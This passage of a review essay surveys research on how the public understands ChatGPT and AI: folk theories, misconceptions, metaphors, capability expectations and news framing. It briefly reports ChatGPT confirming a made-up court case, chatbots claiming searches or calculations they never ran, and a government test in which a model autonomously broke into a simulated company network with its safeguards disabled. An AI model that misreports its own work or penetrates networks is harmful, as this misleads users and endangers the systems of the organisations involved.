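| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | n.s. | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | n.s. | 0.11 | n.s. |
| Support for bans | n.s. | 0.30 | n.s. | −0.15 | n.s. | n.s. |

The descriptions strongly affected what people thought of Corion but only modestly affected their opinions of AI in general. Sentience increased moral concern more than autonomy did in the two experiments that compared them directly, though the gap was narrow in the largest experiment. Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, but those averages include ratings of Corion itself, so they are a poor measure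 of wider attitudes.

Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment. The researchers note that the third took place after ChatGPT's release, when the news climate was different. They also suspected that the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" had confused people, but removing them in the fourth experiment did not bring the effect back. The most convincing explanation is that people fill in what a description leaves out. The second experiment's description did not specify whether Corion was independent, and people who read that it had feelings rated it as far more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). Once the text specified whether it was independent, reading that it had feelings raised perceived autonomy much less (about 0.4) and no longer made AI seem more harmful.

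If this is right, when a company gives its product an emotional manner but doesn't say how far the product acts by itself, users are left to guess. The warm persona in Jang's essay would tend to bring out sympathy more than fear, while features that let ChatGPT carry out tasks without supervision would be more likely to bring out fear. However, Corion is an extreme case, with "unlimited sensing capacities" in one version and complete independence in another, and nobody in these experiments used a real assistant.

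For most outcomes, the description of one assistant changed opinions of AI in general, as one would expect if people judge the whole field by a single example. The exception was support for bans, where the effects were inconsistent and disappeared in the largest experiment. People who thought AI harmful were also more likely to favour bans (the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58), yet making AI seem slightly more harmful did not reliably increase support for bans. General attitudes to AI may influence both answers, or the effect on bans may have been too small to detect. If only about half of a shift in perceived harm carried over to opinions on bans, the shift of 0.11 in the fourth experiment would become roughly 0.05, which would take many more than 1,451 people to detect.

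## What people think happens when they type a question

Participants in the Corion experiments read a description of what the assistant could do. People who use ChatGPT see a text box, a short pause and an answer, and have to guess what happened in between. Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers had spent years studying such guesses, mostly about social media.

### Theories about Facebook and Twitter

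Facebook's software shows people only some of what their friends post, and for years many users did not know this. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, and 25 of them believed that their feed showed everything their friends posted. If they missed a post, they assumed that they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers had built a program that showed each person the posts Facebook had left out. One participant had never seen any posts from a certain friend and had concluded that the two of them were not close.

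The other 15 knew about the selection. Three had heard of it from sources such as other people and news articles, but most had worked it out by using the site. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that there were too many posts for anyone to see them all. Everyone who managed a Facebook page knew, because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post reaches. People who had been members for longer were no more likely to know.

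People act on their theories, even wrong ones. Eslami and colleagues cite the example of teenagers who thought Facebook favoured posts with commercial keywords and so added product names to their own. Some of the people they interviewed deliberately ignored certain friends to see less of them. Two to six months after the interviews, 25 of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email said they had changed how they used Facebook. But ten people did not reply, and the researchers had spent up to three hours showing each person how Facebook selected what they saw. The figure is therefore better evidence of what people do with a new theory than of how often they change their habits unprompted. Theories also vary widely, even about one product. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports ten theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users.

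People can form theories about a system from the news before anyone has used it. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would use an algorithm to rank posts by relevance instead of showing them in chronological order. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 of their tweets, classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. About 23% of the hand-classified tweets expressed a theory of what the algorithm would do. Most of these theories were vague, such as that algorithms ruin things, but three in ten named a criterion such as popularity or Twitter's interests.

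Users with more specific theories about the algorithm tended to make more specific complaints. In 69% of the tweets that accused Twitter of chasing money and stated a theory, the theory was that the algorithm would show people what Twitter wanted them to see. Users who expressed only general anger most often described the algorithm as a nameless outside force. This matters for safety demands because a company can act more easily on a request to keep tweets in chronological order than on a complaint that algorithms ruin everything. But each tweet supplied both the theory and the complaint, so the link may partly reflect that some people write more precisely than others.

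Theories can also go out of date. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, studied LGBTQ+ users of social platforms and argued that constant platform changes force users to keep revising their theories. ChatGPT's users have the same problem, since it answered without web access in 2022 and now often searches first. Someone who understood it well at the start could be wrong about it today.

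### When the system describes itself

ChatGPT's users can ask it how it reached an answer, which Facebook's users could not do when a post was missing from their feed. The fluent, first-person explanation they get is also generated text, and it may describe a search or a calculation that never took place. This gives users an additional but unreliable source of theories about how ChatGPT works.

According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people form beliefs about language models quickly and with little effort because they interact with them through conversation, as they do with other people. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, found that interviewees in the United States and India lacked words for how chatbots produce language and fell back on "thinking" and "reading". These words are weak evidence of what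 people believe, since someone who says a phone "thinks" it is in Paris doesn't usually believe the phone has thoughts.

For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with people who had no special knowledge of AI. The participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how the chatbot works, what it is like, and what users can expect of it. They built these theories partly from their own chats and partly by comparing chatbots with familiar objects. They also interpreted technical terms they had picked up, such as "machine learning". Relying on these terms is risky, since a person could easily take "learning" to mean that ChatGPT learns from each conversation. Li and colleagues found that the theories influenced how people used chatbots, much as Eslami and colleagues had found for Facebook.

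### A database, a script or a guess

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog about education and technology, reports an analysis of their public data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer.

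With four answers to choose from, 28% is barely more than the 25% that blind guessing would produce. The wording may have put some people off, since "guessing" sounds like a criticism and "the exact answer" sounds like praise. The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web or a set of files before they reply. Even then, the model composes the reply word by word from what it found and can misreport it.

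The script theory has some basis in experience too, because refusals and safety messages often come in nearly identical words.

Regular users did no better than everyone else. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database, and both differences from everyone else were well within the survey's margin of error of 3.2 points. This resembles the finding that years of using Facebook did not teach people about its selection of posts. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question twice usually gets two differently worded answers, which a stored answer would not explain. But people who are satisfied with the first answer have little reason to ask again.

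Mishra's post breaks down answers to a related question, how AI systems learn to write, by age and education. Overall, 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates did better than people without degrees. Older people leaned towards the programmers' rules, and the youngest adults, Generation Z, were the most likely to be right. Frequent users also did better on this question, but not on the one about how a reply is produced. The 23% were partly right, since people did write sample answers for OpenAI's post-training, but far too few to cover every question.

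If 39% of adults knew how AI learns and only 28% knew how it answers, at least 11% were right about how it learns but wrong about how it answers. They may imagine that AI has read a whole library and now fetches passages from it. That is a sensible picture of a machine with a good memory, and it leads people to expect that every answer is recorded somewhere.

### Where people think their words go

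People also have ideas about who receives what they type into a chatbot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 Americans to start booking a hotel with two chatbots and stop before the final step. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The participants entered invented personal details, then drew a diagram of where they thought the details had gone and explained it aloud.

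People drew Gemini in four ways. Four drew it as the main actor, which passed information to Google but which they trusted less than Google. Four saw it as a window through which they dealt with Google, and four saw no difference between the two. The other nine left out Google the company and drew Gemini as an agent that dealt directly with the hotel service. All 21 drew ChatGPT as this kind of agent, passing information from the user to Expedia, and nobody included OpenAI.

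Participants were also much less worried about ChatGPT, with only five of the 21 having privacy concerns about it, compared with 20 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues link this to the simpler mental model. ChatGPT displayed the Expedia logo, a familiar name that seemed to explain where the data went, while Google's services blended into one another. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because among the nine people who drew both chatbots as agents, eight worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Google's reputation is a likelier cause, since several participants assumed that it stores everything and uses it to sell more advertising. The tasks also differed, because ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time and sent people to Expedia instead.

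Six of the 21 people interviewed thought privacy notices were unnecessary in ChatGPT, while all 21 wanted them in Gemini. The interviews took place around early 2024, when Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini, and 21 people are too few to represent a country. Still, a product can apparently be so prominent that people don't think about the company that makes it. Someone who doesn't think of OpenAI as holding the conversation is unlikely to ask OpenAI to delete it.

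The participants' requests were fairly modest and practical. They wanted a short, clear notice before a chatbot collects booking details, a way to see which companies hold their data, and deletion at any time or automatically once a task is finished. Some compared this to the controls they already had for cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. Wang and colleagues would go further and legally require companies to disclose every party involved. Unlike a delete button, this would correct the mistake in the diagrams.

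### Twenty metaphors for AI

Researchers also study people's mental models by asking them what AI is like. The method comes from research on social media. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from over 3,000 people. Cheng, Niederhoffer, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *From tools to thieves*. In 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors in total. Software sorted these by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged the results into 20 groups.

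| Trend, May 2023 to August 2024 | Metaphor groups, with their share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Rising | Assistant (8%), robot (8%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), god (1%) |
| Falling | Search engine (9%), computer (7%), library (5%), mirror (4%), synthesizer (3%) |
| No clear trend | Tool (10%), brain (10%), future shaper (5%), genie (4%), life form (2%), animal (2%), unexplored realm (2%), folklore character (1%), thief (0.5%) |

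To score how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that fills in blanks. They replaced "AI" with a blank and compared how probable the model found a human pronoun and "it":

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

"He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. The share of metaphors above zero rose by 34% over the period. To measure warmth, the researchers represented each metaphor and a long list of words as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. A metaphor scored higher the more it pointed towards words for warmth and away from words for coldness. Average warmth rose by 41%. A similar score for competence fell by 8%, even though the models were improving quickly.

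Both increases are relative to the starting level. Warmth scores range from −1 to 1, so a 41% rise from a low start may be a small absolute change. Scores for single answers are also erratic. "Shoddy thief" scored as warm, while a comparison to a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Averaging over a thousand answers a month smooths out much of this. The metaphors also shifted in the same direction as the scores, with people comparing AI more often to teachers and friends and less often to computers.

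People's metaphors also helped predict their trust in AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, date and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in people's trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. But people who already trust AI would naturally choose a flattering comparison, and the companion video produced less trust than the tool video, which suggests that warmth does not simply cause trust. Women described AI in more human terms than men did, yet trusted it less.

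The share of metaphors comparing AI to search engines and libraries fell, yet a year later 45% of survey respondents believed that AI looks up answers in a database. Both findings can be true because a metaphor often describes a role, while the survey question was about how AI works. The same person could call AI an assistant and believe that it works by searching a database.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the shift

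Cheng and colleagues discuss the shift towards seeing AI as more human alongside the growing use of AI assistants and the release of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, but they do not claim that ChatGPT caused it. Their data begin six months after ChatGPT's launch, so they cannot compare metaphors from before and after it. The data also omit May to July 2024, so they don't capture any immediate reaction to OpenAI's demonstration of a new, expressive voice for ChatGPT or its withdrawal of the Sky voice, both in May.

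More people did start using ChatGPT, but this growth is unlikely to explain the whole change. In August 2023 a survey by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, found that 19% of Americans had used it in the past three months and that 69% had used no chatbot at all. Pew Research Center's figures for ChatGPT use rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% by early 2025. If users and non-users had each kept the same habits of description while the share of users grew by those 16 points, users would have had to choose human-like metaphors more than four times as often as non-users for the share of such metaphors to rise by 34%. The people in the metaphor study came from an online panel and probably took up chatbots earlier than the average American, but a gap of about that size would still be necessary.

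The rest of the rise must have come from people changing how they described AI, whether or not they had started using a chatbot. ChatGPT could have contributed by becoming what people think of when they describe AI. The dip Pew found in the share of people who thought they interacted with AI several times a day hinted that "AI" was coming to mean chatbots. A person who once compared AI to a computer could then compare it to an assistant without believing that any particular system had become more human. This does not explain the rise in comparisons to robots, which films or news about new humanoid robots explain better.

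The metaphor data, which are public, could settle part of this question because participants reported which AI tools they had heard of or used, including ChatGPT. If human-like metaphors rose mostly among ChatGPT's users, its influence would look stronger, although people who like talking to machines may also be more likely to sign up. News and conversations with other people would be the better explanation if the metaphors rose equally among people who had never used a chatbot.

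### A court case that does not exist

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief against an airline. The brief cited several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. He later told the judge that he had thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine".

People's theories of how a chatbot works affect what they think went wrong here. None of the studies above tested this directly, so what follows is inference from the theories.

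Someone who believes ChatGPT looks up answers in a database would think that a false record got into it. They would blame whoever added the record or failed to check it, and perhaps the user for searching carelessly. They would ask the company to delete the false case and fill the database only from official court records. OpenAI could not do this, because there is no entry to delete, and the next user may get another invented case.

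People who believe ChatGPT's answers are scripted would think someone at the company wrote the false case. The mistake would then look like carelessness or a deliberate lie, and they would naturally demand an apology, a review of the scripts and punishment for the writer. They may also suspect that the company writes its political answers to order. An investigation would find no author, which could easily look like a cover-up.

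People who think the system predicts words would not be surprised by the invented citation. The training text contained many case citations, and the model produced another that fitted the pattern. They would blame the company for presenting a guess in the same assured tone as a fact, and the lawyer for filing it unchecked. They might ask for published error rates on legal questions and a warning on the specific citation, or ask courts to make lawyers confirm every case they cite. These measures address what actually happened. But people who hold this theory can also be too forgiving, if they conclude that invented cases are unavoidable and stop asking for changes.

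There is some evidence from other subjects that a metaphor can change which remedy people prefer. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read a description of crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation more than people who read a description of it as a beast, though attempts to replicate this had mixed results.

People with different theories may differ less in practice. In the Searchlight survey, 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI system makes things up. Only 28% knew how answers come about, so at least 23% didn't know this but still knew that chatbots invent facts. Mishra's suggestion that belief in a database leads to unwarranted trust is plausible, but this group seems to have heard the warning anyway. Another 18% thought "hallucination" meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system, a misreading that might reasonably lead them to ask for bigger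 computers.

Some demands would also help whichever theory is right. Someone who thinks ChatGPT looks up answers in a database would want a link to the court record it should have used, and someone who thinks it predicts words would want the link because the answer may be made up. Requiring a working link to the decision would have let Schwartz discover the mistake before he filed the brief.

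## What people think AI can do

A lawyer who has seen ChatGPT summarise a contract well may expect it to be good at finding court decisions too. That would be a sensible guess about a human colleague, because people who read contracts well usually know how to look up a case. But a language model can be good at one task and bad at the other, and most users have seen only a few answers from which to learn what it does well.

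### From one answer to the next question

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions and report the share it gets right. In ordinary use people choose the questions, and they choose according to what they believe the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, wrote the accuracy that people then get as

$$\sum_{x} h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

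Here *f* is the model, *x* is a question, *t* is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the share of people's questions to this model that are *x*. Because *h* depends on the model, a model that knows more can serve people worse.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users soon discover the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic. They see the second solve a multivariable problem, assume it can do any mathematics, and give it all three kinds of problem. If they ask each kind equally often, the second model gets a third of its answers wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes.

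Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to see how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments. The questions came from 79 sets that researchers use to test language models, and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

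For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so they don't judge everything by a single answer. The researchers had to train a program to find the pairs that changed people's minds. A small language model from 2018 predicted these changes better than larger, newer ones, so people's inferences seem to follow fairly regular patterns.

Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, larger models matched them worse, because a short exchange left people too confident in the largest models, such as GPT-4. That result depends on predictions of what people would believe, not observations of people delegating real work, and the models are now old. The survey also didn't name a model, so it isn't evidence of whether the ChatGPT name adds to people's confidence. The experiments with the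 imaginary assistant Corion are better evidence of how people generalize from one assistant to AI as a whole, and the effect there was modest.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

People also guess wrong because they judge AI by human difficulty. In 2024 Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect a language model to struggle where a person would and succeed where a person would. A correct answer to a hard exam question therefore raises expectations too far, and a blunder on something a child could do lowers them too far. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described GPT-4's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier" because it did well at some tasks and badly at others that looked much the same.

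People also make mistakes when they use their expectations of other people to predict what a model will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted other humans' choices much more accurately than an AI's. The experiment concerned preferences, which may have no right answer, so it extends Dreyfuss and Raux's finding beyond factual questions.

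Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how that ability shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because its wording confuses her. A model can also fail a test for a superficial reason, such as being unable to reply in the required format. Judging a model by its answers can therefore lead to anthropomorphism or to the opposite error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called *anthropodenial*, dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human. ChatGPT probably encourages both, since its fluency makes it seem more like a person than it is, while its occasional absurd mistakes make it seem to repeat words without understanding them.

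### Smarter than its users

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 American users of language models, conducted in January 2025. Nearly half (49%) thought the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought the models were "a lot smarter". Another 18% thought the models were about as smart as they were, and fewer than a quarter thought the models were less smart. The answer "a lot smarter" was chosen by 30% of women and 20% of men.

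The 49% isn't a reliable measure of overestimation, because respondents decided for themselves what "smart" meant. The models of early 2025 could recall more facts than any person and write passable code in many programming languages. Only 39% of users said that their main model showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time, so at least a tenth must have called the models smarter than themselves without seeing that capacity. They may have meant only that the models know more, which would fit the widespread idea that ChatGPT looks up its answers.

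Other answers in the survey are clearer signs of misplaced trust. Of the respondents, 57% said their main model seemed to act confidently, and 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a model's answers. Even so, 76% were satisfied with the models' performance.

Later surveys included people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 how well AI could do 14 workplace tasks. For research, 75% rated it at least as good as humans, but only 44% did for service and support, perhaps because many people have had bad experiences with automated help desks. Respondents could have based these ratings on news or hearsay as easily as on their own use of AI.

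Frequent use of AI does not seem to bring much accurate knowledge of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users averaged 49% correct and all adults 48%, while random guessing would average 50%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use increases confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also take up AI sooner, a possibility the survey can't rule out because it didn't follow anyone over time.

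### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the US public in August 2026. It found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 39% of US adults did. The staff work with some of the strongest models every day, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much distance from the technology affects expectations.

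Park (2026) summarizes the study in Korean in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The researchers asked 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 28% of their own working time by 2030, while staff expected 75%.

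The public's 39% is probably slightly too high as a share of all adults, because the researchers left out people who answered "not sure". Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "not sure" option, although they could skip questions.

Staff could be right because they see more, or too hopeful because people who expect great things from AI apply to work at AI companies. Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in rapid progress. But staff and the public rate present abilities similarly, which counts against the idea that the public underrates its chatbots. By insiders' standards, the public seems to underrate how fast the systems are changing, which is hard to learn from a chat window because each new version looks much like the last.

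Sacher and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in experience with AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so the public and staff seem to reason similarly from different starting points.

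The public's expectations can change quickly. When the pollsters repeated the survey from 17 to 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44% in a month, the largest change on any item. Between the two surveys, public alarm about AI surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Such a fast rise is hard to attribute to people's own conversations with chatbots.

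The gap is wider in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), where experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030 and the public expected 10%. That is well below the public's 28% in Anthropic's survey, even though assisting with work is easier than doing it. Answers evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

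### Five hours in a simulated network

An office manager asks ChatGPT how to make the company network safer. A few seconds later, the manager has a list: install updates, use long passwords and train the staff. The advice is useful, but a good search engine could have found something similar.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported how OpenAI's strongest public models performed against a simulated company network it had built, called Zero Energy (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network's security design had passed a review and nobody had deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find and exploit a route by themselves. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in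 computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The comparison is limited because the simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, so an ordinary subscriber can't just ask ChatGPT to do the same. But when ChatGPT refuses a request to break into a network, the user doesn't learn whether it could have done so, and may put the refusal down to prudishness.

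The rest of the difference comes from how people use the models. In a chat, the user reads one reply and decides what to ask next. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and can work for hours between instructions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August such agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. By contrast, 80% of the users in Elon University's survey relied on free versions, which usually offer weaker models or tighter limits.

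AI companies also work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios. The column contrasts a manager who uses AI as a cleverer search engine with an Anthropic data scientist who is frightened by the same technology. These are illustrative types, not people from a survey, and the column probably overstates how unimpressed the public is, given that three quarters of Americans think AI matches humans at research. But it does explain why warnings from AI companies can sound like advertising, since the evidence for them is often something the audience has never used.

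Officials responded to AI's cyber capabilities without waiting for the public to notice them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Features that people imagine

Users can also be wrong about simpler things, such as whether the assistant can open a web page. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such mistakes among people who write code with a chatbot. They began by collecting examples from about 45 researchers at a workshop and from earlier studies. Some programmers said ChatGPT was searching Google when records showed that web search was off. After a chatbot told one user that a task would take several weeks, the user came back weeks later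 for a progress update. A colleague of one of the authors believed that uploading a data file would stop the model from inventing facts about it.

O'Brien and colleagues then read 500 conversations about the programming language Python from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. These chats could reveal users' misconceptions because the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's models, could not search the web, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations. A user who pasted in a web address and asked for a summary, for example, was asking for something the chatbot could not do. They found signs of mistaken beliefs about web access, running code, non-text output, access to the user's own computer and how recent the model's information was.

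They call these *potential* misconceptions because a log doesn't record what a person was thinking, and some users may have been testing the chatbot. The study also doesn't estimate how common the mistakes are among ChatGPT users in general.

Many of these beliefs have since become true. In 2023 OpenAI offered paying users an optional tool for running Python code, and it later turned the tool on by default. A user who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT remembers nothing may now be telling it more than they want it to keep. An assistant's abilities also vary with the subscription and the app, and asking the assistant isn't a reliable way to find out.

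### Looking for faults on purpose

People might learn more about AI by deliberately looking for its faults than through ordinary use. In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make language models from eight organisations produce false or harmful answers. The headline results counted how many attempts worked and did not measure what the participants came to believe.

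The closest evidence on what people believe comes from the experiment with the fictitious assistant Theta. People grew warier of replies that contradicted themselves but not of replies that were wrong. They apparently find it easier to learn that a chatbot makes mistakes than to spot a particular mistake.

Searching for faults could also mislead people. Those who want to catch a chatbot out tend to pick questions that are easy for humans, such as counting the letters in a word. Dreyfuss and Raux's findings suggest that seeing it fail these questions would lead them to expect too little of it on hard tasks. A better exercise might follow the format of Vafa and colleagues' survey, in which people commit to an estimate before they see the result. Someone who did this with twenty questions from their own job would learn where they expect too much of the chatbot and where they expect too little.

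### What each mistake would do to safety demands

Mistaken beliefs about what AI can do should affect what protection people ask for, though not all in the same direction. The effects in the table are inferred from the beliefs themselves.

| Mistaken belief | Demands it would probably weaken | Demands it would probably strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers on a few subjects make ChatGPT reliable on most others | Published error rates for each kind of task; human checks on important answers | Limits on AI that can outwit people |
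| A silly mistake shows that AI in general is weak | Safety tests of powerful models before release | Accuracy warnings; keeping chatbots out of schools and clinics |
| AI in 2030 will be much like today's | Rules made in advance, such as outside inspection of unreleased models | Putting present harms first |
| ChatGPT has searched the web or run the code, when it hasn't | Labels showing which tools an answer used | Complaints about the websites it supposedly consulted |
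| ChatGPT forgets each conversation, when it doesn't | Controls over stored personal details | None obvious |

None of the studies above tested these effects directly, by changing what people believe about AI's skill and then asking which protections they want. The Corion experiments came closest, but they varied the AI's independence and feelings, not its skill, and their effects on support for bans were inconsistent. A study could easily show a random half of its sample the Zero Energy result, with its caveats, and then ask everyone about testing models before release.

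Anthropic's survey of late 2025 is a weaker test. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and they presumably had the most practical knowledge of it. They supported government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else (74% versus 71%) but were markedly less likely to say that development should slow down or stop. They were also younger, more often male and keener on new technology in general, any of which could explain the difference.

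Some demands may depend little on what people think AI can do. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Anthropic found that people were more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it did well, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for research and data analysis, where they rated it most highly. Knowing more accurately what AI can do would probably not persuade those people, because they object to giving it the job at all.

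## What the news made of ChatGPT and whether audiences followed

In July 2023, only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Most people with an opinion of it had formed it second-hand, from friends, social media or the news. Researchers have described in some detail how news coverage of AI changed after November 2022, but few studies have also measured whether that coverage changed readers' minds.

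### Agenda-setting and framing

The more often the news covers a subject, the more important people tend to think it is, an effect called *agenda-setting*. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw reported that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of a presidential campaign much as the news did. *Framing*, the way the news presents a subject, affects how people think about it once it has their attention. In an experiment published in 1997, Thomas Nelson and colleagues showed people one of two television reports on the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Viewers were more willing to tolerate the rally if their report presented it as a matter of free speech than if it presented it as a threat to public order.

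*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) measured how newspapers framed AI by having three trained graduate students answer 40 questions about each article, including whether it mentioned benefits or costs and whom it quoted. The students counted benefits that an article presented as certain or possible, but not those it called unlikely. The researchers checked the students' agreement on a subset of the articles using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The scores were generally above 0.80, which most researchers accept as reliable.

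Even a reliable count of frames describes only the articles. Readers skip most of what a newspaper prints, choose outlets that suit their views and often disagree with what they read. Journalists and readers also react to the same events. Google searches for AI and news articles about it both jumped right after ChatGPT's launch, and the product could have caused both. To separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of ChatGPT itself, researchers need to know who read what and how those people's opinions changed afterwards.

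### Six months before and six months after

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after. It uses 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Most earlier studies had used newspapers such as the New York Times, which fewer people read. The final sample, without duplicates and irrelevant pages, has 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

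The monthly average of articles about AI rose from 132 before ChatGPT's launch to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these averages don't support. Some outlets had barely covered AI before. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection dated from before the launch.

The researchers then analysed the sentences with *frame semantics*, a linguistic theory in which "frame" has a narrower meaning than in the study of news. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles that people and things play in it. In one of their examples, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" calls up a frame named Warning, which has roles for the speaker and the topic. Software labels "artists" as the speaker and "against using AI-generated images" as the topic. A count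 of negative words would not show who is warning whom about what. The software found 420,155 frames in the collection, and the researchers compared how often each type occurred before and after the launch.

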